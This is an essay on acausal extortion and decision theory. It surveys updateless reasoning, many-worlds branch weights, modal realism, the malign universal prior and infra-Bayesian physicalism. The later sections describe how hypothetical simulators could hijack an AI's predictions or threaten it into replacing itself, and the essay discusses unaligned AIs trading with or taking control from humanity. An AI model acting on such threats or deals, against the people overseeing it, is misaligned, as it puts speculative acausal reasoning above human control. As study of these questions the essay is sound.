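The permissive rule allows her either to refuse or to comply, so it doesn't support Parabalt's claim that complying would be irrational. The rule of carrying on as before does require her to refuse, but it has awkward results in other cases. Someone who is complexly clueless about bed nets would have to keep her money, or go on giving if she already gives. The rule would also require a person who was already doing what the extorter wanted to continue.

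Refusing has consequences, even if it is called "not acting". If extorter 1 were more likely to exist than the other, not knowing this wouldn't protect her from its threat. At most, her ignorance can make refusing reasonable given what she knows.

Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* defends a weaker claim, that rational agents *may* ignore outlandish possibilities. It contrasts two people who ask for pocket change. One is a shifty man who offers to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in an alternate dimension, and the other is a warlord who offers to release medicine he is withholding from millions of children. The spell is a clear example of an outlandish possibility, but the acausal extorter is harder to classify. The extorter needs no magic, and physics seems to allow each part of the story. However, the target has even less reason to believe in the extorter than in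 the shifty man's spell, since nobody has made her an offer.

A comment under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* gives a practical reason not to spend more time calculating this probability. Many questions would matter enormously if anyone could make progress on them, but they are unimportant in practice because nobody knows how. This reasoning leaves open what the probability is.

### Dealing with agents that do not exist

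All of these rules assume that the target should care how likely the extorter is to exist, given everything she knows. An updateless agent instead chooses her policy using her prior, so she gives weight even to histories she has since ruled out.

The standard example is the counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her a much larger sum, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. An updateless agent pays even after seeing the coin land tails, when she can no longer receive the reward. By the same reasoning, she might make a deal with another agent and keep to it after learning that the other agent doesn't exist.

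#### The case for such deals

In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares objected that the future humanity that was supposed to reward AIs for sparing people may exist in very few branches. If humanity is 75 evenly balanced quantum events away from success, it succeeds in only about one branch in 4 × 10²². Even if the survivors in those branches traded away everything they had, they could barely get the others a single star.

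One commenter answered that an updateless AI wouldn't use that fraction. Before anyone works out whether humanity succeeds, a reasonable credence might be 15 percent, the figure others in the discussion attributed to Soares. An AI could use that credence to make a deal with humanity's possible superintelligence, much as a person can bet on a distant digit of pi before calculating it. It would discount the deal for the risk that the superintelligence never exists.

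The commenter expected such deals to be common. An agent that fears never existing, or ending up with nothing, may offer very generous terms. An AI that dealt only with partners it knew to be real would miss those offers, but one that accepted them would sometimes give up resources and get nothing back.

#### The case against

Soares replied that an agent loses something by ignoring a fact, so it should agree to reason without using that fact only if it gets something worth more in return. Knowing a distant digit of pi is worth little, but knowing whether one's own civilisation is competent is worth a great deal, and it is hard to reason well while setting that aside. Soares compared the proposed deal to a contract that becomes void if anyone reads the fine print. The commenter thought this misplaced, because a superintelligence would be making the deal and need not reason as poorly as the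 people who built it.

Soares also thought that including nonexistent partners would make every deal harder, because far more partners would compete for attention and each would have more trouble directing resources to one particular AI.

Armstrong (2017) argues in *Acausal trade* that an existing agent gains nothing by committing to deals with agents that don't exist. Someone who expects to face coin tosses like the predictor's does better by deciding beforehand to pay, but nobody can decide anything before existing. Suppose a predictor tells an agent that someone with completely different values had an even chance of being born in its place, and asks it to serve those values a little. A deal might have been fair before either existed, but the agent now has nothing to gain from it.

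He allows that the deal may be worth keeping if many other agents enforce it, or if the agent can't tell whether it is a simulation that someone is running to negotiate the deal in advance.

#### What this does to threats

Soares's test treats threats and trades differently. A trading partner can reward the target for disregarding the fact that the partner doesn't exist, but an extorter offers her nothing. If she knew that there was no extorter, she would have no incentive to reason as if there might be one, and a nonexistent extorter couldn't punish her for not doing so.

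But the target doesn't know this. She has no observation to ignore, so an updateless target and an ordinary one start from the same q. If the threat involves copies, her situation also resembles Armstrong's exception, because she can't tell whether she is one of the extorter's simulations.

Being updateless does change how she treats the number of copies. In the earlier example, q was 10⁻⁹ and the extorter ran 10¹² copies. Suppose it runs them whatever she does, and inflicts harm h on each copy that refuses and none on the others. An updateless target adds up what each policy would do to everyone in her position, rather than estimating how likely she is to be a copy.

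| What she cares about | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from complying | She should comply if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total for everyone in her position | 1,000 × h | 1,001 × c | h is slightly larger than c |
| The average for people in her position in each world | 10⁻⁹ × h | c | h is more than a billion times c |

These are the same thresholds that self-indication and self-sampling gave. Refusing to update replaces the dispute about probability with one about whether a trillion people suffering is worse than one person suffering. Most people find that question easier, and they usually answer that it is a trillion times worse, which is the less favorable answer for the target.

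The extorter has a similar problem, because it can't observe its targets and has to threaten people who may not exist. Let r be the fraction of the people it simulates who are real. It gains G only when a real person complies, but punishing a simulated refuser costs C whether or not she has a real counterpart. With f for the share who comply and S for the cost of finding and simulating each one, extortion now pays only if

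r × f × G > (1 − f) × C + S

In an earlier example, an extorter that gained 1,000 units from each complier and lost 1 unit on each refuser could profit if only about 0.1 percent of its targets complied. If one simulated person in 1,024 is real, it needs more than half of them to comply, and if one in a million is real, it needs about 99.9 percent. If it also loses 1 unit for each person it simulates, it can't profit in either case, even if everyone complies. This protection against extortion disappears if every person the extorter could simulate really exists somewhere, because r is then 1.

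## What changes if every possible agent exists somewhere

Some theories imply that every possible agent exists, though perhaps where no signal from here could reach it. If one of these theories is true, the target has to ask how much weight the extorter has, rather than whether it exists. An agent's weight is the share it gets in a calculation over many worlds that all exist. The inequality from the first section keeps its form, with each agent's weight in place of its probability, so an extorter with a weight of one in a billion matters as much as one that exists with a probability of one in a billion. Believing that every possible agent exists therefore changes her decision only if the weights differ from her earlier credences, or if there are no weights.

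### Branch weights in many-worlds quantum mechanics

In the many-worlds interpretation, the Born rule gives each branch a weight equal to the squared magnitude of its coefficient in the quantum state. In the earlier formula for two branches, the coefficients were c₁ and c₂. If c₁ is 0.6 and c₂ is 0.8, the branches have weights of 0.36 and 0.64. In other interpretations, these are the probabilities of seeing each result.

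The forum user who described the alien with an obedient superintelligence argued that, if many-worlds is correct, every possible outcome occurs, so the scenario is "guaranteed to take place with probability 1". Some branch probably contains such an alien, because the branches include whatever the laws of physics allow from the universe's actual starting state, and no known law rules the alien out.

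Even if the threatening agent is certain to exist somewhere, its target can't multiply the threatened harm by 1. Suppose a quantum lottery gives each ticket one chance in ten million of winning. Under many-worlds, a buyer is certain to win in some branch, but if she paid almost the full prize for a ticket, she would end up poorer in branches that hold 99.99999 percent of the weight. An alien that punishes the opposite behaviour is also certain to exist in some branch, so the target can't use certainty of existence as a reason to obey one demand over the other.

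The same user argued that extortion must benefit the extorter, because the target gives in somewhere. How much it benefits depends on the weight of the branches where she gives in. The extorter described earlier gains 1,000 units from each target who complies and loses 1 unit by punishing each one who refuses. If the target gives in only in branches with a millionth of the total weight, the extorter gains 0.001 units on average and loses almost 1.

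Weights also restore some of the protection that the target loses when everyone the extorter could simulate is real. An extorter that values outcomes by weight gains little from a complier in a branch a thousand times lighter than its own, much as it would if only one in a thousand simulated people were real. But an extorter in an unusually light branch has an advantage, because influence over a heavier branch is worth more to it than the resources it uses in its own.

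In this version, physical and abstract beings still differ. Physics provides a weight for each kind of alien but not for Pascal's God or a mugger who can create 3↑↑↑↑3 people, so the target still needs an ordinary credence that they exist.

### Many copies in a light branch

In reply to the objection about weight, the forum user said that enough copies could make up for a light branch. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) describes a case that supports this. A fair quantum coin toss determines whether a simulator comes into existence. If one does, it runs vast numbers of simulations of people like us. Suppose we reject self-indication, the assumption that having more observers makes a world more probable. If only one result of the toss occurs, the probability that we are simulated is about one half. Under many-worlds, both results occur, and the simulated observers are so numerous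 that their total weight far exceeds that of the others, even though their branch has only half the weight.

The earlier extorter, with q = 10⁻⁹ and 10¹² copies, shows how large the effect can be. Let q now be the weight of its branch. The target could use either of two rules:

| Rule | Only one outcome occurs | Both branches exist |
|---|---|---|
| Count every observer in her state, each with the weight of her branch | 10⁻⁹ | 0.999 |
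| Divide credence among branches by weight, then among the observers in each | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

The figures show her credence that she is a copy, and both columns assume self-sampling. Under the first rule, the copies' total weight is 10⁻⁹ × 10¹², or 1,000, compared with about 1 for the originals, so self-sampling no longer protects her if many-worlds is true.

Elga's Indifference principle doesn't settle which rule is right. It applies to people within a single possible world, and all the branches are part of the same possible world. But someone who gave every observer equal credence regardless of weight would expect two results with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 equally often, and experiments show otherwise. Both rules in the table fit those experiments, in which each branch contains one observer. The rules differ only when somebody makes copies of an observer, and nobody has tested that.

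For a target who cares about the total suffering of all copies, the choice of rule makes no difference. As Bostrom points out, the expected number of simulated copies, weighted by branch, is no greater under many-worlds. The target faces the equivalent of 1,000 suffering copies whether the extorter exists in a billionth of the branches or has one chance in a billion of existing at all. Many-worlds makes the threat worse only for someone who cares about her own experience and follows the first rule.

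Even under that rule, the copies outweigh the original only if the extorter's branch has enough weight. Suppose the extorter exists only if 75 quantum events, each with a 50% chance, all turn out in its favor. Its branch then has a weight of about 2.6 × 10⁻²³, and the 10²⁵ copies that a planet-sized computer could run outweigh the original by about 265 to 1. If it needs 100 such events, the original outweighs the copies by more than 100,000 to 1. Parabalt objected that nobody knows the weight of their own branch. The comparison requires only the ratio between that weight and the extorter's, but that ratio is also unknown.

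### Lewis's modal realism

David Lewis held that for every way a world could be, some world is that way. In his view, the other worlds are as real as ours, nothing passes between them, and "actual" works like "here" because it refers to whichever world the speaker is in. The alien then exists, and so do extorters with unlimited computation and any god who could exist but doesn't have to. A possible being exists somewhere whether or not it is physical.

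Modal realism also doesn't assign weights to worlds. On this view, there are infinitely many worlds with extorters that punish refusal and infinitely many with extorters that punish compliance. We can match them one to one or two to one, as with the endless lists of gods in the previous section, so neither kind has a definite majority.

One objection to Lewis's view was that if deceived people really exist in other worlds, we should worry that we are among them. Lewis replied that we already knew such deception was possible, and that calling the other worlds real gives us no new reason to think we are deceived. Likewise, the target's credence that her world contains an extorter should equal her old credence that the one real world contains one, so q stays the same. Her evidence that her world obeys familiar physical laws also counts as much as before.

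The other objection was that nothing anyone does can matter if everything happens somewhere anyway. Lewis accepted that the total over all worlds is fixed, but thought people are right to care about what they do themselves and about others in their own world. On his view, an extorter that wants X done in other worlds has nothing to gain from a threat, because no threat can increase the number of worlds in which X happens.

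In a forum debate more than 14 years after Roko's post, one participant asked how the target could know which of so many extorters to obey. Another suggested that she might notice hints, as people do with someone who isn't being honest with them. But an agent with no causal contact can't send hints to the original, and a copy who received them would no longer have the original's experience. A target who really saw such hints would know she was in a simulation, and the threat would be an ordinary causal one.

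### Weights in the mathematical universe

The physicist Max Tegmark proposed that every mathematical structure exists physically and that our universe is one of them. This would include an enormous range of beings, but some supporters of similar views have suggested a way to weight them by description length. Wei Dai came up with a version in the late 1990s and has since rejected it. If a world takes a bits to describe and picking out an observer within it takes b more, the observer's weight is

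2^−(a + b)

This is the complexity prior, applied to things that all exist.

Under this rule, extra copies don't automatically increase the total weight. Picking out one of 10¹² similar copies takes about 40 extra bits, which divides each copy's weight by about 10¹². Their combined weight is therefore about the same as that of a single copy that needs no extra bits. Yudkowsky wanted copies to share a fixed weight in this way, and the rule gives a reason they might.

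If every possible agent exists, gods with a consistent mathematical description exist too, so physical and abstract beings differ only in degree. The complexity prior still gives more weight to aliens that evolve under simple laws than to gods. An extorter's computation no longer has a physical limit, because a short program can describe a universe that runs forever.

An extorter could still give the copies it makes more weight by putting them where they are easy to pick out. Suppose it takes 300 bits to pick out the original in her universe, but only 200 to pick out the copy in the extorter's. If the extorter's universe takes 50 more bits to describe, the copy still needs 50 fewer bits in total, so its weight is about 10¹⁵ times the original's. These numbers are illustrative, but Paul Christiano's argument about how an ideal reasoner would make predictions relies on the same advantage.

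### Christiano's argument about the universal prior

The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, applies the complexity prior to strings of data. A string's probability is the total weight of the programs that print it. Someone who has seen 0101 predicts the next digit by comparing the probabilities of 01010 and 01011. The programs are only hypotheses about her data, so she doesn't have to believe that the universes they describe exist.

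Christiano argued that simulators might control a substantial part of this prior. Mark Xu explains the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* with the example of predicting what a person will type. One program simulates our universe and picks out the typing. Another simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and record the typing in a place that is easy to describe. The second program could be shorter, and the prior doesn't penalise its long running time. The inhabitants could then predict accurately until a prediction affected a decision they cared about, and change that prediction.

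Xu compares this to a programming language in which programmers must type every letter ten times. The shortest way to write almost any long program would be to switch to an ordinary language with one command. Any security flaws in the ordinary language would then return, however safe the awkward one was.

He estimates that about 16 bytes could describe a universe based on the Game of Life (a grid of cells that follows a few simple rules), a starting pattern that produces intelligent life, and a rule for reading the output. His range for such universes is 10 to 1,000 bytes. The data behind an important decision would contain at least a megabyte, so the description of the simulators' universe would be a very small part of any program that fits the data.

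The simulators can also choose which predictions to focus on. The universal prior depends on the choice of programming language, and they could concentrate on languages in which their own universe has a short description. Xu guesses that they would care about only one in a million to one in a billion versions of the prior, and only one in a thousand decisions. Focusing on those would multiply their influence by between 10⁹ and 10¹², equivalent to 30 to 40 bits.

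The many-gods objection is that simulators with opposite goals would cancel each other out. Xu answers that a universe's weight falls so quickly with complexity that the simplest universe may dominate. If 100 universes had equal weight, the simulators in each could try to exert influence with 1 percent probability and otherwise leave the others alone. The objection is therefore weaker against these simulators than against an unspecified alien, although a human target still couldn't work out which universe was simplest or what its inhabitants wanted.

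Another objection is that the simulators would need enormous amounts of computation to work out how people in other universes make decisions, and might prefer to use it for something else. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* contains a dispute about whether they could do it at all. The objection is that the argument works only if understanding the prior well enough to control it takes less computing power than using it. The reply is that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem vary greatly in efficiency.

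*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* now accepts that a flaw in the universal prior may leave room for an attack, but keeps many reservations. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* claims that a more general argument can replace the part about the prior. If so, choosing a different prior might not avoid the problem.

### Bridge rules and infra-Bayesian physicalism

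Vanessa Kosoy, who does mathematical research on AI alignment, thinks the simulators' advantage comes from treating an agent as separate from the world. In the standard model of an ideal learner, the agent and its environment exchange only actions and observations. The laws of physics alone don't predict what such an agent will observe, so each hypothesis also needs bridge rules, which translate physical quantities such as quantum fields into observations such as the pixels of a camera.

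In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) think bridge rules probably take more bits to describe than the laws of physics do. Simulators can shorten the bridge rule for their simulation by writing its output in some simple physical quantity. In the podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan 2022), Kosoy supposes that this saves 100 bits. The simulation then becomes 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, times more likely relative to the ordinary world, and the AI is practically certain that it is in a simulation.

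The simulators can now threaten the AI by making it predict that something horrible will happen unless it replaces itself with a program they choose. Filan points out that if the AI always obeys, it never finds out whether the prediction was true. This threat needs only one simulation, because the shorter bridge rule has the same effect as the large number of copies in the earlier examples.

The simulators can keep a learner from quickly discovering the right bridge rules by giving it no mistakes to learn from, even though a few hundred bits is not much data. Kosoy and Appel add that a 500-bit advantage is a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, too large to treat as a minor delay in learning.

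#### An agent that looks for itself

Kosoy and Appel's alternative starts with an embedded agent, whose hypotheses describe the physical universe together with the outputs of computations, without referring to the agent's point of view. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places where the universe runs it.

Suppose the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers its own program receiving a red room as input, and compares what happens if the program raises the left hand with what happens if it raises the right. If the physical universe would look different, the universe runs the program on that input, and the hypothesis predicts a red room. If the universe would look the same, the hypothesis doesn't predict one. If the two cases partially overlap, the probability is in between.

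This test requires the agent to be uncertain what its program will do. If the agent assigned an exact probability to every output, almost every program would count as running. The "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory therefore uses sets of probability distributions, somewhat like Weatherson's ranges, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case. An agent inside the universe also can't hold a complete model of it, and the sets allow for this.

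Since no hypothesis needs bridge rules, simulators can't gain an advantage by shortening them. Kosoy and Appel claim that attacks would still be possible, but that the simulators' hypotheses would no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one.

The number of copies also stops mattering. In the interview, Kosoy considers two servers running the same AI. They seem to be two copies if they are in different rooms, but the count is less clear for a single computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors, or one with thicker wires. She concludes that a universe either runs the agent on a given input or doesn't. An extorter with 10¹² copies is then no more probable than one with a single copy, and the earlier figure of 0.999 does not arise.

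The theory also gives an embedded agent a reason to disregard many of the worlds in which everything happens. If a hypothesis implies that the universe runs the agent on every possible input, the agent's policy usually makes little difference to the result, so the hypothesis has little influence on the agent's choice. Kosoy has also sketched a version of quantum mechanics in which each measurable quantity takes one value, with the usual Born probabilities, and there is normally only one branch. If this version works, the alien in another branch need not exist.

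#### What remains unproved

Much of this work is unfinished. Kosoy and Appel worked out the mathematics for finite cases, but they had not defined a simplicity prior for their hypotheses or proved that their agent learns efficiently, and they called their definition of what follows from a policy tentative. To rule out the attack, Kosoy would need to prove that agents in the same universe who reason this way would agree on whether they are in a simulation, which she only conjectures. She also says that some agents built on the standard model might discover the physicalist view on their own, which would make the new theory less necessary.

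The theory's most awkward feature is what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make the world worse. The destruction of the universe is therefore always the worst outcome, and for a selfish agent, extra copies of itself can never be a net harm. An extorter couldn't frighten such an agent by threatening to create suffering copies of it, but only because the agent doesn't count them as bad. Most people think some lives are worse than no life at all. Kosoy later called this the strongest objection to the theory and said every solution she knew of meant accepting something philosophically strange. According to a later note in the article, there seem to be ways around the principle.

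### Reasoning about the whole population

In 2023 Andrew Critch proposed "acausal normalcy" as an alternative to stories about a single hostile agent. He suggests starting with the norms that most civilisations would accept. Behaviour that the whole population values could bring benefits from many agents at once, whereas a deal with one distant agent pleases only that agent. Civilisations could also influence which norms the population adopts by refusing certain kinds of trade.

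Critch also rejects the assumption that distant agents must simulate each other. If A simulates B, who is simulating A, who is simulating B, the simulations never end. A proof can avoid this. Let x mean "both civilisations follow the norm", and let □x mean "there is a proof of x". Each civilisation adopts the rule of following the norm if it can prove that a proof of x would make x true. The argument, known as Payor's lemma, then takes six lines:

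1. x → (□x → x), by logic alone.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because line 1 is provable.
3. □(□x → x) → x, which is the rule both civilisations adopted.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because line 4 is provable.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Both civilisations therefore follow the norm, and neither has simulated the other. The lemma applies to any agreement whose parties adopt such a rule, so it doesn't determine which norms they will choose. It also doesn't give an extorter leverage over a target who hasn't adopted such a rule about the extorter's demands.

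Critch expects many of the norms to concern respect for boundaries, such as getting consent before entering someone's home or a civilisation's region of space. An extorter that copied people to coerce them would presumably break such norms. A commenter mentions a related argument that distant agents would coordinate to avoid causing the outcomes the others consider worst.

Wei Dai questioned whether the population would look like this. Civilisations might instead work out their ultimate values and merge them into a single utility function. He also thinks human civilisation has a high risk of losing control to AI, and he sees no reason to think human civilisation is unusual in this. If he is right, much of the population might consist of unaligned AIs that other civilisations created by accident, and their norms would be even harder to predict.

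Critch replied that merging values also requires norms about boundaries. For example, the parties have to decide whether to add or multiply their utilities, and how to deal with a party that exaggerates its preferences to get a larger share. He had already said that AIs would probably not discover and obey these norms automatically. His reply answers the point about merging, but it leaves open what a population of mostly unaligned AIs would accept.

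Another reviewer doubted that humans could guess the norms. For example, most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for reasons unknown to us, which would create a norm against them. The reviewer also thought that searching for proofs would take too much computation in realistic cases, and that nobody knew how to extend such results far beyond simple versions of the prisoner's dilemma. More powerful agents might also leave humans out of their agreements.

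Bostrom is more open to norms at this scale, though he considers everything from a unified population to one in constant conflict. He suggests that, for all anyone knows, almost all misaligned AIs might have similar goals. If so, Dai's unaligned AIs might agree on a great deal, but they would be less likely to make opposite demands that cancel out.

Bostrom also thinks humans could have a prudential reason to follow such norms, because what happens to them might depend on it. For someone who would otherwise act differently, this can have the same structure as extortion, as in Baumann's example of a law that punishes bystanders. A policy of refusal would probably be less effective here than against a lone extorter, since agents that already enforce a norm on one another have little reason to abandon it when one civilisation refuses.
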